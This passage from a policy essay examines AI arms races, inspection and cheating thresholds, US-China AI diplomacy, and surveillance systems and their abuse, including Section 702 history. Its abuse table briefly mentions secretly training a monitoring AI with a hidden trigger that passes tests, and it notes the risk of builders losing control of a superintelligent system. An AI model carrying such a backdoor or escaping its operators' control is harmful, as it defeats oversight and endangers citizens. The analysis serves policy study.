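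A neutral inspectorate could see everything and report only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that in principle this removes the trade-off between transparency and security. In practice, each side has to believe that the inspectors are impartial and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated them, and Iraq's experience gives little reason to believe the second. *Defense-favoured coordination* suggests that secure AI systems could serve as the intermediaries. Unlike a human inspector, an AI system can be wiped after each inspection, but both sides would still have to trust whoever built it and the chips it ran on.

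Drexler addresses the subject briefly in a note to *Coercive Cooperation*, where he writes that uncertainty "is sometimes stabilizing" and calls "tailored opacity" the counterpart of structured transparency. States would apparently choose what to leave unknown as carefully as what to reveal, for example by publishing how many launchers they own but moving them at random. He does not say how a rival could tell this from concealment, a distinction American officials failed to make about Iraq.

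### Flaws in shared software

When both sides use the same software, fixing a flaw protects them both. An agency that finds a flaw can report it to the manufacturer, or keep it secret for use in attacks and leave its own country exposed to anyone else who finds it.

Governments report some security flaws and keep others for spying. In the United States, officials from several agencies make this choice case by case, under rules published in 2017. The National Security Agency (NSA) said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that figure does not measure how valuable the others were. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, which may let its agencies see a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

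Keeping a flaw secret can lead to harm. The NSA had used a weakness in Windows for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean used the tool to lock more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

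Keeping flaws secret used to look safer than this episode suggests. In 2017, before AI began finding flaws by the thousand, researchers at RAND estimated that outsiders would rediscover only about 6 per cent of a secret stockpile in a year. If rivals' tools now tend to find the same flaws, a hidden flaw is less valuable and more dangerous to leave open.

Reporting a flaw in a rival's defences gives up a way to attack and reveals that somebody has been looking. An inspector who spots one while checking the code therefore has a reason to say nothing. Rivals could reduce this temptation by building their systems on the same control program, so that anyone who hid a flaw would also be leaving it in their own defences. But a state planning an attack could quietly repair its own copies first, and a third party who found the flaw could disable both sides' defences at once.

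## Whether rivals would agree, and how they would get there

Two governments could have affordable defences and workable inspections and still prefer to race, because each hopes to win. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler presents this choice in a payoff table with illustrative numbers.

| | B builds mutual defence | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds mutual defence** | Both get 95 | A gets −100, B gets 100 |
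| **A seeks dominance** | A gets 100, B gets −100 | Each gets 100 or −100, and nobody knows which |

The table has no separate entry for a state that arms only to deter. Drexler argues that when nobody can predict how a war would go, arming for "peace through strength" looks the same in practice as arming to win.

He thinks that well-informed states with confidence in each other would choose mutual defence, but the payoffs alone imply that they would not. If each side has an even chance of winning a race, racing is worth 0 on average. When B builds mutual defence, A gets 95 by joining in and 100 by seeking dominance. When B seeks dominance, A gets −100 by sticking to defence and 0 by seeking dominance too. A therefore does better by seeking dominance in both cases, as does B, and they end up with 0 each when they could have had 95. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual confidence does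 not solve it, because a state that is sure of its rival's restraint can still gain 5 points by seeking dominance.

The gap between 95 and 100 is small because Drexler counts mainly material welfare, and a country that AI has made hundreds of times richer gains little from taking the rest. He admits in a footnote that this may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering land a nation holds sacred.

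### How good inspection has to be

Even a modest risk of getting caught can cancel a gain of 5 points. Let q be the probability that inspectors catch a cheat in time for the other side to respond. The deal then collapses into a race, which the cheat wins with probability p. That race is worth 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. A cheat who escapes detection gets 100, so cheating is worth on average

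100(1 − q) + q(200p − 100) = 100 − 200q(1 − p)

This is less than 95 when q is greater than 0.025/(1 − p). The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a government that values mutual security at only 60, perhaps because it wants territory that the agreement would leave under others' control.

| Cheat's chance of winning the race after getting caught | Detection needed if mutual security is worth 95 | Detection needed if it is worth 60 |
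|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 75% | 10% | 80% |
| 90% | 25% | No rate is enough |
| 95% | 50% | No rate is enough |
| 97.5% or more | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

On Drexler's numbers, inspectors could deter evenly matched rivals from cheating even if they caught only slightly more than one cheat in 20. This very low figure depends on several assumptions. The calculation uses average payoffs, so a government that fears ruin more than it values victory would need even less deterring. It also assumes that every race has a winner. If there were a one-in-five chance that both sides lost, for example in a nuclear war, even a strong favourite could win at most 80 per cent of the time, and 12.5 per cent detection would be enough.

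Other assumptions make the bar too low. A state that has cheated for six months begins the race six months ahead, so its chance of winning after detection is higher than it was when it signed. Detecting the cheating that late is little better than not detecting it.

The minimum also applies only to a state that is certain its rival will comply. Suppose the odds in a race are even and inspectors catch 25 per cent of cheating. Against a rival that complies, complying is worth 95 and cheating 75. Against a rival that cheats, complying is worth −75 and cheating 0. A state should therefore comply only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to do the same. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheating, 11 per cent is enough. Better inspection deters cheating and also makes it less dangerous to trust a rival that cheats.

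### The trust dilemma

With inspection, the choice becomes Jervis's stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. In their example, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table seems to misplace the lone racer's payoff, but the intended order is clear from their text.

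With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The main difference from Drexler's table is the value of winning alone, which is 2 out of a possible 10 instead of 100 out of 100. Katzke and Futerman accept the premise, used to argue for racing, that a superintelligent system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this advantage would make the race ruinous. A rival facing defeat might attack the data centres first, the builders might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and those who did control it would have unchecked power over their own country.

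Their argument is weaker if AI improves gradually, because rivals could then keep pace and nobody would win decisively. It also requires governments to believe in the dangers. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that they would lose control of a superintelligent system they built, and a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if they did not, which they consider just as bad. They therefore build it, although they would rather nobody did. If inspectors could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, they would hold back.

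Katzke and Futerman want states to refrain from building superintelligence, while Drexler wants them to build enormous defences. A state with factories full of interceptors may have much less to do in order to cheat than a state that must restart a dismantled superintelligence project, so the value of cheating in Drexler's world is probably closer to his figure than to theirs.

### Changing course late

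Drexler thinks it is unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing now, so the pivot he describes in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* would come "late in the game, but before a crisis". In the meantime, technical teams would study how to deploy defences and verification quickly, analysts would work out how AI might change what each country sees as its interests, and experts in rival countries would talk unofficially.

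He sketches how this might lead to an agreement. The studies and unofficial talks give officials a set of plans that nobody yet intends to use. As AI advances, uncertainty about the race alarms governments enough that they reconsider and begin negotiating over these plans. AI systems help them settle details too intricate for diplomats alone. Early inspections build confidence, and both sides then change their forces within months. Arms manufacturers and intelligence agencies have less reason to resist than in ordinary disarmament, because they get contracts to build and check the defences.

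The weak point in Drexler's case for cooperation is timing. The case depends on neither side knowing who would win, but he also says that nobody could be confident of winning until late in the race, if then. A late pivot might therefore come just as the leader was becoming confident. If a state put its chances of winning at 50 per cent, a 5 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it from cheating. If it later put its chances of winning at 95 per cent, the chance of detection would have to be 50 per cent. If it put them above 97.5 per cent, it would have no reason to sign.

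The best time to change course is after the factories exist and before the leader knows that it is ahead. Nobody knows whether such a time will come. Governments' beliefs about their chances matter as much as the real odds. If each of two rivals thinks it has a 98 per cent chance of winning, neither will sign an agreement, although at least one of them is badly wrong.

### Coercive cooperation

One government may see the case for mutual defence before the other does. Drexler says the other might resist because it doesn't understand that such defences are possible, because its armed forces are organised around winning, or because it fears that its rival will exploit any concession. He proposes "coercive cooperation", in which the first government presses the second to accept an arrangement that benefits both. The pressure would come from the dangers of the race and from ordinary diplomacy.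 The second government could press back in the same way, and some of its officials would probably welcome the pressure.

Drexler borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between warnings and threats. A country that says it will defend itself when invaded is giving a warning, because it would obviously do so anyway. If it promises to answer an attack on an ally with nuclear weapons, it is making a threat, and others may doubt that it would accept the consequences. Drexler would rely mostly on warnings. A government can warn that an uncontrolled race might destroy both countries, and it does not have to promise to punish anybody. He would support such warnings with published technical analysis that the rival's experts could check.

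The distinction between a warning and a threat is harder to keep in practice, because the government giving the warning is also racing. "This race may kill us both" is a warning if both sides would race regardless. But if government A speeds up its programme because government B has refused to sign, B can reasonably treat A's earlier statement as a threat. Drexler would call the faster programme a natural response. He argues that if B refuses mutual security after understanding that it is feasible, this is a sign of possible hostile intent.

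Inferring hostile intent from a rival's refusal could be dangerous. Gorbachev rejected Reagan's offer to share missile defences because he did not believe it, and Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because they might have helped his enemies find him. A government may also accept the theory and still think that its inspectors would see too little or that its rival's inspectors would see too much. Published analysis could answer some doubts about the technology, but it could not show that the next president would keep a promise to share defences.

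### The passage itself

Suppose two governments, A and B, do agree, and each needs 6,000 interceptors to stop the other's attack. A can build 1,000 a month and B only 500. After six months A is safe, but B has only half the interceptors it needs and must wait another six months for the rest. If these are missile shields, both countries also have to pass through the range of shield sizes at which a first strike is most tempting.

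A could slow down to B's pace or give B some of its interceptors. Either way, A would give up an advantage when it was worth most. The obligation would also fall on the side that inspection deters least, because the leader is more likely to win a race. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the leader more closely, although the leader has more bargaining power to refuse.

The two sides could limit the danger by installing interceptors in small batches, perhaps 100 at a time, with each side waiting until inspectors had confirmed the other's latest batch. Neither could then openly get more than 100 ahead. But if each check took three days, 60 batches would take 180 days, however fast the factories were. If half of the batches fell within the dangerous range, the two countries would spend 90 days in it. Smaller batches would limit how much a side could gain by cheating at any one time, but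 would also give it more opportunities to cheat.

Inspection may also arrive after the weapons it is supposed to control. War on the Rocks draws a lesson from the negotiations for a nuclear test ban in 1963. Satellites and other distant sensors could detect tests in the atmosphere, but telling underground tests from earthquakes sometimes required a visit to the site. The Soviet Union offered at most three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty left out underground tests, which both countries continued for decades. An AI treaty could similarly limit data centres, which satellites can see, but not the software inside interceptors. Counters built into chips are years away, so governments that changed course soon would have to rely on cruder checks.

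One state also has to move first. Under Drexler's payoffs, a state that gives up its bid for dominance alone risks the full −100. It could start with steps that leave it little worse off if the rival does not follow, such as patching software or stockpiling masks. Gorbachev's troop cuts in 1988 were a larger step, but he could risk them because the Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional promise, in which one state commits to cooperate if the other does. The state has to suffer if it breaks the promise, and a public statement is only a weak commitment of this kind.

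The leader may lose less by moving first than it thinks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models and copy proven methods. If American companies delayed releases, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement and probably keep its lead. These estimates are rough, and they apply to AI models. Slowing American interceptor production would not slow China's.

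### Primacy, sabotage or a halt

Mutual defence competes for governments' attention with other strategies, one of which is to seek dominance over rivals. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman, who collect these views, add that most American politicians had a vaguer goal of leading in technology generally.

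The best argument for primacy is that an authoritarian rival might otherwise gain it first, and that no available inspection could rule this out. Katzke and Futerman answer that the leader faces a trap, because the rival will copy the work and erase the lead if its spies can get into the project, and may attack to stop the project if they cannot. In the early nuclear age, Soviet spies did help to end the American monopoly on atomic bombs, but nobody attacked the United States while it held that monopoly, from 1945 to 1949. However, the Soviet Union could not have struck first with nuclear weapons then, as China and Russia could now.

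Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to missile strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers because data centres are easy to damage. To keep the situation stable, they propose that governments agree on ladders of escalation, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also want states to keep AI chips from terrorists and to compete economically.

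Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the critics of this idea and breaks the idea into three claims, using the case where the United States is ahead and China resorts to sabotage.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American work by at least six months | 60% |
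| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they rest on specific objections. AI progress has no obvious red line like the launch of a missile, so the leader can add computing power a little at a time without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. China might fear retaliation or expect to catch up, and American companies might move their work underground. Delaney also gives replies to these objections. Vague red lines can still deter, as they do when Russian aircraft approach NATO airspace, and a rival that starts with cyberattacks shows where its limits are before anybody fires a missile.

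Sabotage and mutual defence partly conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues list a missile shield that removes a rival's ability to retaliate among possible "superweapons", so states that followed their strategy might sabotage the defences Drexler wants. Deterrence by sabotage also needs data centres to stay vulnerable. For readers who favour it, Delaney suggests stopping short of the highest level of cyber security. Drexler's sequence, by contrast, begins with software that nobody can break into.

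The two strategies might still work one after the other. In the calculation above, cheating is worthwhile because the cheater may win the race that follows. If the other side could sabotage the cheater's project and cut the cheater's chance of winning from 95 to 50 per cent, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 50 to 5 per cent. Delaney reaches a related conclusion, that a balance based on sabotage would last only if each side could verify what the other was building.

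Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Coalition members would limit the scale of training and keep using today's safe applications. A halt would remove the uncertain race, but it would also rule out much of the AI that Drexler needs to build the defences. A government cannot pursue both at once, though it could halt first and build later.

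### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks. The talks go back to a May 2026 summit in Beijing, which China said had produced a formal dialogue. Washington issued no matching statement at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

In late September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start or which incidents would count, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that the two governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents and then agree on a threshold. Chris McGuire,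 a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks these results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In terms of Drexler's payoffs, neither side yet thinks it has lost the race.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign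 data centres.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By China's account, they promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

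No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control and named no limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the new understanding covers far more decisions than that, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what counts as a major military action, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

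Researchers have gone further than the governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines how the two countries could check each other's safety commitments. They discuss oversight of developers, technical proofs, and monitoring of the computers that AI runs on. They find that these methods are at different stages of maturity and call for more research and testing. The paper concerns the safety of advanced models, which inspectors could perhaps examine without entering a military base.

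Checking who gave an order is much harder, because an inspector would need access to the command system. The rule could also get in the way of the defences that Drexler describes, because if an officer has to approve each shot, the defence may be too slow to stop a large attack. If a commander can instead approve a whole night's air defence in advance, software can fire thousands of interceptors and still comply. Neither government has said which kind of approval it means.

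## Defence, surveillance and power at home

An agreement between two governments does nothing about attackers who work for neither of them. If AI lets a few people design a pathogen or build a drone swarm, a state has to find those people, and the search may give it power over everyone else. The worry has four steps:

1. A few people could do enormous damage from inside their own country. They might make a pathogen in a rented laboratory, arm hobby drones in a workshop, or run a stolen AI model on hired computers.
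2. The authorities have to find them before they finish, because nobody may be able to stop the attack afterwards.
3. Nobody knows in advance who they are, so the authorities have to monitor a great many innocent people.
4. Whoever runs the monitoring can also watch opposition politicians, journalists and judges.

Large conspiracies often give themselves away, because any member might talk. AI weakens this protection by doing work that used to need a team.

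Plotters are rare, so even an accurate system mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 100 plotters, and an AI system flags 99 per cent of them and one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. To tell them apart, officials would need to know more about everyone it flagged.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), takes this argument furthest. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a history in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and Bostrom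 thinks we were lucky that these are hard to make.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. In the default condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them.

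Punishment does not deter people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, and restricting materials fails if the materials are everywhere. Making people less destructive helps little, because one determined person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom calls this group the "apocalyptic residual" and suggests that halving it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

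The remaining option is policing that catches people while they prepare an attack. In what Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom assumes this would cost $140 per person a year, and calculates that monitoring everyone on earth would then take less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments would have to build the system in advance, because a new danger might give only hours of warning. They could leave it switched off, but he admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

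Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question. He offers it as one reason for more surveillance, to be weighed against other considerations that he mostly leaves aside, and he does not recommend the panopticon. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, overstated his position, its author acknowledged after a reader objected.

Even total surveillance might not be reliable enough for the worst case. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, it has about 8,000 members. Suppose each makes one attempt, and a single success would devastate civilisation. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping every attempt, the police could miss no more than about one in 76,000. Police in every country would have to meet this standard, because a pathogen released in one would reach the others. Surveillance on this scale might also turn more people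 against the society that imposed it.

Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends once people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. His argument for watching everyone therefore applies only to weapons that are easy to make from common materials and that no affordable defence can contain.

### How much monitoring each defence needs

Many defences need far less than a panopticon.

| Defence | Whom the authorities have to watch | Where it falls short |
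|---|---|---|
| Masks, clean air, software with proofs | Nobody | People have to install or wear them |
| Testing sewage for new viruses | Whole districts, without identifying anyone | It finds an outbreak only after it has started |
| Screening DNA orders, tracking AI chips | Customers of a few companies | Attackers may find another supplier |
| Vetting and monitoring laboratory staff | People in certain jobs | It misses home laboratories |
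| Tracking motors, batteries and chemicals | Buyers of common goods | Most buyers are innocent |
| Reading messages or filming daily life | Everyone | Some attackers still get through, and officials can abuse it |

A choke point is a stage that every attacker must pass through and that only a few suppliers control. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers do not own the machines. He would also license amateur biologists and check the backgrounds of workers in certain laboratories. These measures affect thousands of people instead of millions, but they work only while the technology is hard to copy. If a cheap machine could make long stretches of DNA at home, monitoring a few companies would not catch its owner.

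The three threats in the original argument differ in how much of a choke point they have. Pathogens have a partial one in DNA synthesis. Training a very powerful AI model takes so many chips that governments can look for the data centre, but a stolen copy can run on far fewer chips. A drone workshop has hardly any choke point, because it buys the same parts as hobbyists and film crews. Interceptors might stop its drones without anyone monitoring the buyers, but the cameras and microphones a city uses to detect drones would also record the people below.

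Each defence also reduces how much the next one has to stop. If masks and clean air can hold an outbreak to a few thousand cases, the police no longer need to stop every attempt to start one. A government that bought these protections first would have a weaker case for reading everybody's messages.

### Drexler's sealed boundary

Drexler disputes the step from wide monitoring to power over everyone. He thinks that AI could examine almost everything while officials saw almost nothing. For threats such as hijackings, bombs and bioterrorism, Drexler describes a design that works roughly as follows:

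1. Rich data flow into a secure computer system that no official can browse.
2. AI inside the system follows any clue, but can report only specified kinds of threat.
3. Investigators who receive a report may ask a limited number of questions, all about that case.
4. Strong evidence of a serious threat unlocks more information, much as a subpoena does.
5. Officials who can act receive only what they need.

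For example, the AI might detect that three people have each ordered a harmless piece of DNA, that the pieces together make a dangerous virus, and that the three have been talking to one another. It would report a possible pathogen project without naming them. Investigators could then check the orders. If the orders confirmed the suspicion, the key-holders could release the names. Nobody could use the system to find out who had attended a demonstration.

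Drexler expects that limiting the number of questions would prevent mass surveillance, and it probably would. It would do much less to protect a government's opponents, because there are few of them. If officials could examine 10,000 people a year in a country of 100 million, the average citizen's risk would be one in 10,000 each year, but officials could still examine every legislator, senior judge and newspaper editor. The limits on subject matter and the demand for evidence therefore matter more than the limit on the number of questions.

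The system would also hold a detailed record of everyone's life, which a later government that removed the controls would inherit. Deleting data after 90 days would limit the damage, but the system might then miss a plot that took a year. Drexler acknowledges that larger systems are more complex, have more ways to fail or be broken into, and require more trust.

### How an official could abuse it

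| Stage | Possible abuse | Safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining threats | Add "extremism" and apply it to the opposition | Publish the list, and let only the legislature change it after a delay | A majority may want the change |
| Updating the AI | Secretly train it to flag opponents as bomb-makers | Experts chosen by several parties test each version and record its hash | A hidden trigger may pass the tests |
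| Supplying data | Plant false evidence | Record the origin of every item, and let the accused challenge it | Someone may forge the original |
| Asking questions | Call a search something else so that it does not count | The system counts every release of personal data | Officials may search another database |
| Unlocking more | Put pressure on key-holders | Different bodies appoint them | One party may control all those bodies |
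| Declaring an emergency | Suspend the rules | Emergency powers expire, and judges review each use | The legislature may keep renewing them |

With shared keys, it is hard to stop abuse without also blocking proper use. Suppose five people hold keys and each has a 20 per cent chance of giving in to improper pressure. If any three can unlock the data, improper access succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, it succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. But if each holder also has a 5 per cent chance of being out of reach in a real emergency, requiring all five blocks proper access 23 per cent of the time, while requiring three blocks it only about 0.1 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the holders act independently, which they will not if the same leader appointed them all.

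Officials will want to be able to bypass the keys in emergencies. One compromise would release a single name and address immediately, automatically notify every key-holder and a court, and keep everything else locked. This would not protect against a government that defied the court.

### What happened to American limits

The United States has a long public record of setting and changing limits on surveillance at home. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after agencies had spied on civil rights activists and anti-war protesters. The act required an order from a special court for most foreign intelligence surveillance inside the country. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let agencies collect messages between suspected foreign terrorists and Americans without those orders. Journalists exposed the programme in 2005. Congress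 legalised similar collection in 2007. In 2008 it created Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual court orders and expires unless Congress renews it.

Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice who wants tighter limits on Section 702, told the Senate how its use then spread. The number of foreign targets grew from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024, and the government now uses Section 702 against drug trafficking and to vet travellers as well as against terrorists. Agencies may not target Americans, but they keep the messages that Americans exchange with foreign targets and search them for particular Americans. The FBI has searched for protesters, journalists and members of Congress without proper grounds. From 2018 to 2024 the law required the FBI to get a warrant before reading the results in certain criminal cases, and Goitein reports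 that it never did.

The FBI's own search counts, which leave out repeats, fell sharply after 2021. The 2021 figure comes from The Record and the others from a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The largest drop came after the FBI changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which they had previously searched by default unless they opted out. This is some evidence for Drexler's view that a system's design can restrain its users, but even 7,413 searches would be enough to cover every member of Congress nearly 14 times.

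The recent counts are also incomplete. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) describes a "filtering" tool that let FBI agents bypass the rules. An agent could open a foreign target's messages, choose a name from the list of people in contact with the target, and read that person's messages too. The FBI did not count this as a search, so agents did not record a reason or get approval, and nobody audited what they did. Justice Department officials learned of the tool in August 2024 and reported that it was switched off in early 2025. In March 2026 the court reportedly found that the FBI was using another such tool, and that the National Security Agency and the CIA had similar ones.

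The court ordered the agencies to redesign the tools, according to The American Prospect (2026), which relied on the *New York Times*. The ruling is still secret. Senator Ron Wyden, a longstanding critic of the programme, told the Senate in April that the administration was reportedly appealing so that it would never have to fix the problems. He also said that several administrations had relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 (Congressional Record, 2026). That interpretation is separate from the ruling on the tools, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). A system like Drexler's could count every search automatically, but it could not stop officials from secretly reinterpreting a rule.

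The FBI's director, Kash Patel, claims that more than 99 per cent of its searches follow the rules, a figure he attributes to the court. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* objects that such figures leave out searches that nobody logged. The objection is sound, but it does not show how many of the unlogged searches were improper. In a letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) reported that searches in a category that includes politicians, activists and journalists more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI had refused to explain why. He gave no totals, so the number may have been small to begin with.

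The expiry of Section 702 has not stopped collection under it. The law lapsed in June 2026 because Congress could not agree on a renewal, but existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence testified in November that the volume of collection had not fallen substantially. The government has strong reasons to keep the power. According to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

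Much of this evidence comes from critics, and it concerns only one country. Auditors and judges found the filter tools, and the number of counted searches fell. But the officials under scrutiny held the data, ran the software and decided what counted as a search. Drexler's design would have to take all three jobs away from them.

### AI and the cost of watching

The labour of reading and listening used to limit surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, besides its informers. AI can now do much of that work. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen American groups warned Congress that AI was making it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to analyse Americans' data. The groups also want to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise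 need a warrant to obtain. Limits on a sealed system would achieve little if officials could buy the same information elsewhere.

Different kinds of government have used AI against people who posed no threat of mass violence. American press reports in March 2025 described a State Department programme that used AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas, so that officials could cancel their visas. The same month, Hungary's parliament restricted Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned ones. A very large crowd still joined the Budapest march, and police later said they would not penalise participants.

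United Nations investigators reported in 2025 that Iranian authorities had used drones, facial recognition and a reporting app to enforce the compulsory headscarf. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. The account users had asked ChatGPT to help plan systems for monitoring social media, though the requests do not show that anyone built them.

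The Hungarian case comes closest to a change in what counts as a threat. Police already had the technology, and parliament only had to extend the list of offences it could be used for. The list was set in public law, which did not prevent the change but let citizens see it and protest.

### Open to rivals, closed to citizens

States can easily be more open with their rivals than with their own citizens. When American and Soviet negotiators began talks on limiting nuclear weapons in 1969, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet team's civilians. Drexler cites surveillance flights with agreed limits on cameras as a precedent for his proposal, but such flights mainly inform other governments. Structured transparency could make this imbalance worse, because it is designed to share each fact only with agreed parties. Citizens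 would learn what the two governments had promised each other only if the agreement required them to publish it.

An international inspector could limit a government's power over its own people. The inspector might hold one of the keys, confirm that the system reported only threats on the published list, or take complaints from whistleblowers. Leaders who feared their own people would resist this. Other governments would have little reason to insist on it, since they want to know about a rival's missiles and gain nothing directly from protecting its dissidents.

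International inspections might strengthen governments' power over their own citizens. If a treaty required every country to prevent anyone from making a pandemic virus, inspectors would ask whether each government could detect an attempt. Bostrom argues that where one misuse could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens on grounds of privacy would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists, and other states would have a right to complain. Leaders who already wanted more surveillance could then say that the treaty required it. Stronger control at home would not necessarily make a state less dangerous to its neighbours, either. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that could effectively tax, conscript and persuade their people.

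A treaty that covered only weapons and their factories would largely avoid this. One that also covered pathogens could require screening at DNA companies without requiring anyone to read private messages. Rivals might even favour limits on each other's domestic monitoring, because a system that watches everyone would also catch their spies. But the government that owned the system would probably treat any such limit, or a foreign key-holder, as an attempt to hide espionage.

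## Failure, misalignment and capture of automated defences

Even a government with no wish to misuse its defences could lose control of them. The software could fire at the wrong target, an AI system could pursue aims its operators did not intend, or a person or faction could take over a network built to protect everyone. These dangers require different safeguards, some of which conflict.

### Errors at machine speed

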